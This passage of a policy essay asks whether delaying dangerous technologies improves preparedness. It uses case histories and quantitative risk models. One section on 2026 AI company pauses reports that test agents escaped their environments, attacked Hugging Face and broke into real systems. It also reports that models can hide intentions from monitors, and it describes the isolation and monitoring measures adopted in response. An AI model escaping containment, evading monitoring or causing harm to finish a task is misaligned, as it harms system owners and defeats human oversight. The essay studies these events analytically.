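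This result doesn't settle whether the postponements helped. Supporters can point to the smooth change, but nobody knows how it would have gone in October 2014. In a survey of medical coders that June, 13% said they had been prepared for that date. The practices' answers in June 2015 were also worrying, yet the change went smoothly. They may have finished preparing in the last three months, or their software suppliers may have done most of the work for them. Either way, the surveys are better evidence of when people did the work than of how badly an earlier change would have gone.

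### A date nobody could move

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. The deadline for fixing them was 1 January 2000, which no legislature could postpone. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reports that John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, said the American effort to fix the problem began in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* records that Congress passed its first provisions on the subject in the defence and spending acts for 1997. The deadline had been foreseeable for decades, but organised work to meet it lasted about five years.

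The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K problem between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per person, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). Koskinen thought the rest of the world had spent the same amount. People can plan backwards from a date they know will hold, and much of the American work was over before the final year, since spending peaked in 1998 at about $32 billion (Nextgov, 1999).

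Organisations often discovered how much work they had to do only after they had started. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that AT&T's estimate of its repair costs rose from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. If those firms had been counting on a postponement, they might have discovered the scale of the work much later.

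Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the money was well spent. The commerce secretary, William Daley, said beforehand that doing nothing would have cost far more, and the Senate committee called its final report "Crisis Averted". Sceptics answered that countries which had spent much less also had few failures. This is another case of the preparedness paradox, though the sceptics avoid the usual mistake by looking at places that prepared less. Their comparison is still rough, because a country with fewer old computers had less to repair, and one that bought its software from American firms got their repairs without paying to find the faults. Some of the spending was also useful regardless of how serious the danger was. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* reported that the spending took resources from other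 investments but led many firms to modernise their systems.

### Codes that quantum computers could break

The change to new encryption is meant to protect against future quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that now protects most internet traffic, but nobody knows when such a machine will exist. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common type of key would take about 20 million quantum bits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million, still far more than any machine then had.

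Thirty years of warning led to early research but little early replacement of old cryptographic methods. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for new methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Three months later it proposed phasing out the most common old methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. In 2025 Britain's cyber security agency told organisations to identify by 2028 what they needed to replace, make the most urgent changes by 2031 and finish by 2035.

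Once good methods existed, some of the work went quickly. The internet company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A few browser makers and network companies had switched it on for everybody without most users noticing. But the digital signatures that prove a website is genuine and a lot of old equipment in factories and offices had hardly begun to change.

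Organisations with secret data need to change their encryption well before a quantum computer can break it, because somebody can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. If a hospital needs its records to stay private for 20 years and will take eight years to change its systems, it has to start 28 years before a quantum computer can break the old encryption. Delaying the computer helps even if nobody uses the extra time well, since more of the old secrets will have stopped mattering by the time anyone can read them.

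### The European AI rules

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Companies were due to meet these requirements from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires, for example, that a system be accurate and secure, and the standards are meant to set out how a company can show that its system meets such requirements. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Several governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company can do some work without either, such as listing its AI systems, but it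 risks having to repeat the more detailed work once the standards appear.

The postponement is too recent to compare readiness before and after it. It also differs from the delay people want for the DNA printer, because it delays the safeguard rather than the technology. Companies can keep selling new AI systems before the duties begin. If the extra time produces better standards, later users will benefit, but people treated unfairly by a badly tested system in 2027 will have had less protection than under the old dates.

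### Why some used the time and others did not

The television switch had three advantages that the medical change lacked. Households were short of coupons, and the new money paid for more of them. NTIA was responsible for the coupon programme and could fix its faults itself. The date also moved only once, by four months. HHS was responsible for the medical change, but it could not do the clinics' work for them or stop Congress from moving the date. The postponement added to the clinics' costs, and by 2015 many organisations doubted that the new date would hold.

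These two cases cannot show which advantage mattered most, because they differ in too many other ways. For example, buying a converter box takes an afternoon, while retraining a hospital's staff takes months. The best evidence on the date's effect comes from the medical case, where the same industry did much more in the eight months after the government confirmed the deadline than in the ten months around its second postponement. But that comparison relies on a handful of surveys with changing samples, and insurers made steady progress even though the date was unreliable.

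These cases may overstate how useful delay would be for a dangerous technology. A household without a converter box loses its television, and a clinic that sends the wrong codes does not get paid, so both have a private reason to prepare. The owner of a DNA printer may lose nothing if someone else uses a similar machine to start an epidemic. People who missed the television switch could also catch up afterwards, as about 40% of them did within roughly a month, but catching up after an epidemic would do little to undo the harm. In most of these cases, somebody already knew what had to be done. Only the search for new encryption required people to spend a long time inventing a solution, and it took far longer than any of the postponements.

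In another way, these cases may understate how useful delay can be. The medical deadline was the main reason to work, so moving it removed the pressure. Delaying the DNA printer need not do that, because a government could hold back the machine until 2040 and still require working screening by 2032, enforced with inspections and fines.

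## Evidence from moratoria and long-warned dangers

The television switch and the medical codes could be years late without much danger. Scientists, governments and companies have also halted work because it might cause serious harm, which is closer to holding back the DNA printer. Covid is another useful comparison, because governments had years of warning about pandemics even though nobody had chosen a delay. In each case it matters how much time people gained, who was supposed to prepare what, and what was ready at the end. How much of that would have been ready anyway is usually a matter of judgement.

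### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread or make people ill. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the dispute, scientists at a 1973 conference decided to make their worries public. The following year Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking colleagues to put off some experiments until an international meeting had assessed the risks.

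The letter appeared in July 1974 and the meeting was held at Asilomar, California, in late February 1975, so the moratorium lasted about seven months. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that the participants adopted two principles, that scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment and that its strictness should match the estimated risk. The participants sorted experiments into classes and recommended physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most work then restarted under these provisional rules. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for everyone it funded.

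A short pause was enough partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of their leaders knew one another. The laboratories depended on a few public funders, so the NIH could enforce rules by withholding grants. No company was yet selling anything made with the technique. Much of the preparation also consisted of passing on existing skills rather than inventing new methods, because many of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

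The scientists also had a private reason to act. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing that looks back at Asilomar, cites Berg's explanation that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field. If they produced credible rules quickly, they could get back to work. Not everyone thought the precautions were worth the delay. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and slow efforts to control cancer. He thought scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

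Critics of the 1975 Asilomar meeting say that it reached agreement by treating recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, although Berg had been corresponding with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of genetic engineering. Weapons were covered by a separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Human modification had no similar treaty, and some of the scientists from the 1970s took part in the debate about it 40 years later, when the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it much easier. The scientists were able to agree on laboratory rules in seven months partly because they had set aside the questions that would have taken longest.

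Similar rules would probably have appeared without a moratorium. Scientists were already worried in 1973, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines in Europe and the United States. The moratorium may have mattered mainly because it put rules in place before hundreds of laboratories had learned the technique. Nobody knows whether the rules prevented any harm. Most of the experiments turned out to be much safer than scientists had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s.

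### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists hope to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but an altered virus could start one if it escaped. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that the NIH commissioned, recounts how mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 bird flu in government laboratories added to the debate about these experiments. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding work that seemed likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals.

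*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the pause would last until officials had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy, with no fixed end date. Only the health department had funded the projects under discussion, but the pause applied to every federal agency, so nobody could suspect that researchers would get their money elsewhere. The head of an agency could still allow an experiment that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

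The review took 38 months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the health department resume funding once it had a system for managing the risks. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that the department followed this advice and lifted the pause in December 2017. Its new framework required extra review of experiments that might enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, meaning a microbe likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent.

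So the pause ended with a procedure for making funding decisions, not with safer laboratories or new vaccines. The condition for ending it did not require officials to show that the procedure worked. In 2023, congressional auditors at GAO concluded that the framework gave funding agencies no clear standard for deciding which experiments needed extra review. The advisory board reported the same year that the definition of a dangerous pathogen was too narrow. A virus that spread very easily but killed few of those it infected might escape review, even though it could kill millions.

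Officials have since replaced the framework twice. In 2022 they began reviewing three overlapping policies, which *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* describes, and in 2024 they merged the three into one. In May 2025, just as the merged policy was taking effect, President Trump told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a new policy within 120 days. The new policy took more than 14 months. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that the policy, dated 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for such research. It can apply to any biological agent if the work might seriously harm society, whereas the older rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens.

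Agencies planned to implement the policy in mid-November 2026. It did not cover privately funded research, though CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that a working group would consider further rules. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that banning such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead. If the society is right, banning this research to limit its hazards also hinders some of the preparation for them.

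Some oversight would have existed without the pause. The government adopted rules on potentially dangerous biological research in March 2012 and added rules for research institutions in September 2014. The 2014 rules were not a response to the laboratory mishaps. The pause probably helped produce the special review of enhanced pathogens, and it held up some experiments for three years. But it did not stop privately funded laboratories or those in other countries, so it may have delayed the first dangerous enhanced virus by much less than three years.

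### Seventeen years of warning before covid

Governments had years to prepare for a pandemic before covid, without anyone having to order a pause. SARS, caused by a coronavirus related to the one behind covid, killed nearly 800 people in an outbreak that ended in 2003. Over the following years, H5N1 bird flu killed about half of the people known to have caught it. If time alone were enough to improve preparedness, governments should have been much better prepared in 2020 than in 2003.

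Countries became better prepared for outbreaks in some ways after SARS. They revised the International Health Regulations, which require them to detect and report outbreaks, and gave themselves until June 2012 to build the necessary capacities. About 22% told the World Health Organization (WHO) that they had met the deadline, and most of the others asked for more time. By late 2014, the share reporting that they had the capacities was about 33%. If no country lost capacities it had already built, roughly one in seven of those that missed the deadline caught up in a little over two years. But these figures came from countries' assessments of themselves. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO began arranging assessment visits by outside specialists, called Joint External Evaluations.

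Vaccine researchers made better use of the time. Scientists who studied MERS, another coronavirus disease, learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best prepares the immune system, and companies used the method in covid vaccines. The first volunteer in a covid vaccine trial received a dose in March 2020, about two months after scientists in China published the virus's genome. If a coronavirus as dangerous as covid had emerged in 2003, this vaccine technology would not have been available.

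Stocks of equipment held up much worse. The US government handed out tens of millions of masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them, so in this respect the country was less prepared in 2020 than in 2009. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, a study from the first months of covid, lists shortages of protective gear among the problems facing health services. Someone had to pay for new masks whenever the old ones expired or ran out, whereas knowledge of the spike protein cost almost nothing to keep.

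South Korea's preparations changed much more after an outbreak than during the quiet years before it. The country had a handful of SARS cases and no deaths in 2003, and the government founded a national disease control agency the next year. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS back from the Middle East. Doctors were slow to recognise it, and the government at first refused to name the hospitals where it was spreading. 186 people caught the disease and 38 died.

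South Korea then gave investigators wider powers to trace infected people through phone and bank-card records, and let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It could have made these changes at any time in the previous 12 years. Regulators approved the first covid test in early February 2020, and fewer than 1,000 South Koreans died of covid that year. The reforms don't fully explain the low death toll, because many people were already used to wearing masks and the only land border was closed. But the rapid approval of tests depended on a legal change made after MERS, which would not have been in place if covid had arrived at the end of 2015. The four and a half years between the two outbreaks therefore did make the country better prepared.

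### What preparedness scores predicted

In October 2019, shortly before the first known covid cases, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries out of 100 on their readiness for outbreaks. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index covers how well a country prevents, detects and responds to outbreaks, how well it follows international norms, how strong its health system is, and how vulnerable it is in general. The United States ranked first and then had one of the largest covid death tolls in the world.

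In most early tests, higher scores on the Global Health Security Index did not predict better covid outcomes. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that neither Index scores nor scores from WHO's external evaluations correlated with countries' covid deaths or the time they took to detect the disease. Several other studies found that countries with higher Index scores had more deaths.

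Some of this may be because high-scoring countries are mostly rich, with older populations, busier airports and better death records, all of which raise the number of recorded covid deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, limited the comparison to the United Kingdom and major countries in the European Union, which are more alike. Early in the pandemic, higher scores still went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates.

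This is a moderate relationship. Statistically, the scores account for about 30% of the variation in death rates within a small group of countries, and a researcher who checks several dates is more likely to find one that fits. Still, the change over time could mean that the Index measures how well a country can sustain a long response, including a vaccination campaign, rather than how well it can stop an outbreak at the start. Stopping an outbreak early might matter more if somebody used a DNA printer to make a virus with no existing vaccine.

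Preparedness scores have shown little general improvement. The world average on the Index was 40.2 in 2019 and 38.9 in 2021, and the United States ranked first both times. The 2021 edition included new questions, so the small fall may not be real. The average score in countries' annual self-assessments to WHO has stayed at roughly 60 to 65 out of 100 since 2018.

The flat averages are more worrying than the stable rankings, because countries can all improve without changing rank. They are especially worrying because the pandemic had just made the need for preparation obvious. But health ministries were busy fighting covid in those years, and a few years is a short time to train epidemiologists or build laboratories. The figures are also much too rough to use for estimating the correlation r in the model of preparedness.

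### The AI companies' pauses of 2026

The AI companies' pauses were far shorter, and most came weeks after incidents. In mid-July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their riskier work.

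| Pause | Length | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks for training of models meant for release, longer for its largest planned run | Stronger isolation of test environments, wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, over the summer | Several weeks for high-risk training environments | Automatic blocking of suspicious actions, stricter isolation |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Search for ways to escape, repairs, a bar on internet access |
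| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks for the next model | Transfer of staff to safety work, better protection against theft |

The work that OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring the company added. Software examines the model's internal activity each time the model produces a word or part of a word, and passes worrying cases to other AI systems for investigation. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should stop the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs.

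The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that OpenAI's own research in 2025 found that a model that knows about this kind of monitoring can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning. When OpenAI announced these measures, its largest planned run was still on hold, and it gave no timetable for resuming work on Astra, its most advanced model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in its models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in documents about earlier models, but it added some of its strictest controls only after the break-ins. A Russian-language report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных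 действий моделей* (2026), says new software blocks an action if a model appears to be probing its surroundings or seeking unauthorised internet access, then ends the task and notifies a person. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most training but kept some high-risk environments closed until staff had checked them or updated the software.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that existing tests had missed. The company suspended access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In this case, staff learned what to prepare for by using the model, so they could not have written the new tests during a pause that began before anyone had tried it.

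On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its August safeguards, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The August work had clearly not closed every way out, but this doesn't show that the August pause was useless. Even if engineers repair 15 of a network's 20 exploitable faults, an agent that tries all 20 will still get out. The September incident was also less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, though the difference between two incidents could easily be luck.

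During the pause that followed, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to search for more ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security risk. But no new version had been released, so most users went without the fix for about seven months.

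Outsiders have not yet confirmed how much safer OpenAI's systems are. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported several weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

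The companies would probably have made many of these repairs after the July incidents even if they had kept training. But a pause also keeps risky systems idle while engineers work on the defences, which lowers the danger during those weeks even if it doesn't speed up the repairs. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the summer's slowdowns "a good first step". He wanted predictable limits that outsiders could verify, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

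Anthropic's latest delay is different because no incident prompted it, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that the company had set a higher safety standard than it could then meet. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

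Anthropic is using its six-week pause to move technical staff to safety and security, and to build computing systems that make its models harder to steal, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continues, so the pause may set back Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks. The company says it will wait longer if its security is not good enough in January, but it will judge that itself.

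In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed but depend on how carefully companies build and test their systems. This is a reason to expect extra time to help if companies use it well. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Harmful events and elapsed time

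Most of these changes followed a harmful event or a near miss. South Korea is the best evidence that there was less progress in quiet years, because it had 12 years to prepare after SARS but did far more in less than five years after MERS. Coronavirus vaccines are the main example of steady progress, but MERS brought new attention and money even to that work.

Recombinant DNA is the clearest exception, since nobody had been hurt. Berg and his colleagues understood the possible danger, controlled the experiments and stood to lose if politicians took over. Anthropic's November delay was similar in some ways, although it came after months of break-ins and public alarm. People who work directly on a technology may act on foresight more readily than legislators who have never seen it, but they may also leave out questions that matter to everyone else.

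The pattern appears partly because historians and journalists write more about reforms that follow disasters than about agencies that improve a little every year. Even a harmful event doesn't always lead to better preparation. The 2009 flu pandemic used up much of the American mask stockpile, but officials didn't refill it. The pandemic had been milder than many of them feared, which may have made preparing for the next one seem less urgent.

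If people prepare for a risk mainly after it has caused harm, a delay will usually help more after a limited accident than before it, just as a delay helped more after the prototype in the DNA printer example. But this depends on the first accident being small. MERS killed 38 people in South Korea, and OpenAI could repair the faults that its agents had used. The first misuse of a DNA printer might cause an epidemic as large as covid, and by the time governments learned that they should have prepared, it would be too late.

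## What can get worse during a delay

A society can use a delay well and still end up in more danger. While it waits, a different catastrophe may happen that the technology would have helped prevent, or a careless developer may overtake a careful one.

Another year of delay lowers total risk only if the technology's own risk falls by more than the yearly risk from everything else that the technology would have removed. Let r be the step risk if the technology arrives this year, r′ the step risk if it arrives a year later, and h the other risk that it would remove each year. The delay helps if (1 − h)(1 − r′) is greater than 1 − r, which rearranges to

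r − r′ > h(1 − r′).

The factor 1 − r′ appears because a technology that causes a catastrophe on arrival doesn't remove any other danger. When r′ is small, we can ignore this factor and compare the yearly fall in step risk with h.

Only dangers that the technology would remove count towards h. The DNA printer might speed up vaccine production, so delaying the printer could leave people more exposed to natural epidemics. But the printer wouldn't change the risk of nuclear war, so that risk is no reason to hurry. Superintelligence is a harder case because many writers think a safe one could end most other threats to human survival.

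### Beckstead's calculation for AI

Beckstead's 2015 model for Open Philanthropy made this comparison for advanced AI. He took his figures from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. AI accounted for 5 percentage points of this. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that safe advanced AI would end those other dangers when it arrived. In the model, each year of delay therefore adds about 0.16 percentage points of other risk.

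He could not find a reasonable way to model how much a year of preparation would lower the risk from AI, so he gave an example. If 20 more years of research would halve that risk, from 5% to 2.5%, each year would lower it by an average of 0.125 percentage points. Other risks add about 0.16 points a year, so delay would increase the total risk. Over the full 20 years, the risk from AI would fall by 2.5 points while the other risks would add about 3.3. Society would be much better prepared for AI but still more likely to die out.

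The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else. The table shows what share of the risk from AI a year of delay must remove to break even in Beckstead's model.

| Risk from AI divided by all other risk | Yearly cut in AI risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Halving the risk in 20 years cuts it by an average of 2.5% of its original level each year, which is enough to make delay worthwhile in the last three rows but not in the first two. In the survey, the ratio of AI risk to all other risk was 5 to 14, or about 0.36. If the median participant had instead given 7 points to AI and 12 to everything else, the total would still have been 19%, but the same 20 years of research would have made delay worthwhile.

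The survey is now mainly of historical interest. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most, and Beckstead had little confidence in their estimates. He also pointed out that the other risks are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. Suppose advanced AI is due in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060. Delaying AI until 2055 adds no exposure to the nanotechnology, but delaying it until 2065 leaves people to face the nanotechnology without AI's help.

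When preparedness in different periods depends on shared causes, a delay is less likely to reduce total risk. Suppose its supporters hope for 0.25 points of risk reduction a year, twice as much as in Beckstead's example, because they treat each period as a fresh chance to prepare. In the model of correlated preparedness, a correlation of 0.5 between periods halves the gain from extra time. If risk falls in proportion to preparedness, the reduction is then only 0.125 points a year, too little to offset the risk the delay adds. The delay increases total risk once shared causes remove more than about a third of the expected benefit. With Beckstead's figures, a delay can therefore increase total risk even at a correlation far too low to stop it from improving preparedness.

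### How dangerous is the wait?

If waiting is much safer than Beckstead assumed, delay can still be worthwhile when the correlation is much stronger. McAleese used Ord's 2020 estimates, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) per century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. McAleese estimated the total state risk at about 0.003% a year.

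He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. On those guesses, the benefit of a year's delay would be about 300 times the state risk it added. The delay would still be worthwhile even if shared causes removed 99% of the benefit.

But McAleese thought other new technologies were much more dangerous than any of these state risks. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other risks from human activity, including unforeseen ones, total about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. A superintelligence that arrived first might help people deal with these other risks. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, far less than the one-point benefit McAleese expected. He concluded that an extra year of delay might well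 reduce total risk, but that a delay of centuries probably would not, because safety research would bring diminishing returns while the other dangers continued.

*Pause For Thought* is much more pessimistic about a world without AI. It estimates a roughly 20% chance that AI destroys the world, but at least a 50% chance that without AI, people will be dead or their societies in steep decline within 100 years. At a constant rate, that would be about 0.7% a year, over 200 times McAleese's figure for state risk, although it includes decline as well as extinction. It still argues that short, well-designed pauses could greatly improve the chance of AI going well, partly because most of the other problems will probably take a few generations to become critical.

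Beckstead's example and McAleese's differ mainly in how much a year's preparation reduces the risk, which is 0.125 percentage points in Beckstead's and a full point in McAleese's. Nobody has measured either. McAleese's figure is based on a guess that the problem would take 50 years to solve, and it would be much smaller if the initial risk were 10% instead of 50%.

### Passing quickly through danger

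Delaying technology in general can also keep people in a dangerous period for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a model in which each level of technology has its own hazard, meaning the chance of an existential catastrophe per year spent at that level. Let δ(A) be the hazard at level A and v(A) the speed at which society moves through it. The cumulative risk is

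X = Σ δ(A)/v(A), adding up all the levels from today's onwards,

and the probability of avoiding catastrophe for good is e^(−X).

Suppose there are 30 dangerous levels of technology ahead, each with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, followed by safety. At one level a year, the chance of survival is about 74%. At two levels a year, society spends half as long in danger, and the chance rises to 86%. If progress stops halfway, the 1% risk continues every year and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

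Faster progress can therefore raise the risk over the next few years and still lower it in the long run. The long-run benefit depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain in the end, and a temporary speed-up doesn't change that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the hazard may fall because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their illustration, today's hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, staying at today's level for ten years would lower it by about 0.65 points, so a delay would have to prevent only a modest amount of step risk to offset that.

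The result also assumes that everything speeds up together, including safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safeguards improve with time, however fast the dangerous technology advances. The hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of the technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk totals 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk has no limit, and the chance of survival is zero. Slower progress is safer here because the safeguards don't slow down with it, as with a vaccine trial that takes two years however fast the technology advances.

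The argument changes again for step risk, which comes from developing new technologies. The hazard then depends on the speed of progress, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it vary with the speed raised to a power ζ. If policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ − 1). With ζ at 0, there is only state risk, and doubling the speed halves the total. With ζ at 1, the total doesn't change, because each dangerous experiment has the same chance of disaster whenever somebody does it. With ζ at 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, perhaps because laboratories start the next experiment before they have learned from the last one.

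When both kinds of risk exist, the safest speed may lie between very slow and as fast as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This counts against a permanent halt to all technology, but has much less bearing on postponing one machine while vaccine research and screening continue.

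A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, thought the argument for speed probably fails if the danger ahead is great enough, as it might be with AI. In the basic model, passing through the period of peak risk twice as fast halves the risk from that period, however high the peak is. But moving faster also brings the peak closer, which matters to people alive now, and gives them less time to lower it. The commenter also noted that people could spend a larger share of their resources on safety without changing the rate of growth.

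Wealth may not make societies safer if they fear one another. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, argued that states may pay for dangerous technology at any level of wealth because they fear being conquered.

### A pause that comes too late

A pause can do a lot of harm without postponing the danger. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares a year of normal scientific research with a year in which science stops. Science makes people healthier and richer, but it also brings closer a period in which many more people could make dangerous viruses. Clancy usually assumes that stopping science for a year would postpone this period by a year. But the necessary biology may already be in published papers, with only AI needed to make it usable. In that case, stopping science would not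 postpone the period, and people would still lose a year of medical and economic progress.

The table shows the value of a dollar spent on science, compared with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It leaves out any risk of extinction.

| Added yearly chance of death in the dangerous period | Value of science if a pause would postpone the danger | Value of science if it is too late |
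|---|---|---|
| 0.0021% (from superforecasters' predictions) | 325 | 330 |
| 0.0385% (from subject experts' predictions) | 227 | 305 |
| 0.132% (break-even) | 0 | 251 |

The first two rates come from a forecasting tournament on existential risks. At the highest rate, it makes no difference whether science continues or stops, if stopping postpones the danger. If the pause comes too late to do that, stopping science at that rate loses benefits worth 251 times the cash gift. So the more someone hopes to gain from a pause, the more important it is to check that it can still delay the danger.

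These losses are large partly because Clancy's pause covers all of science. A ban on selling DNA printers would give up much less, and it might still work after the biology was public, because somebody would still have to build and sell the machines. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate technologies this way. He thought useful and harmful techniques were so close together that any division between them would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even several years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society.

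### Overhang

An *overhang* is a stock of unused inputs that builds up during a delay and makes later progress faster. In AI, people worry most about computing power. Suppose a six-year pause stops companies from training more capable models but not from designing better chips, and a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years. When the pause ends, the same budget buys eight times as much computing power as before, and companies may make several years of progress in a few months.

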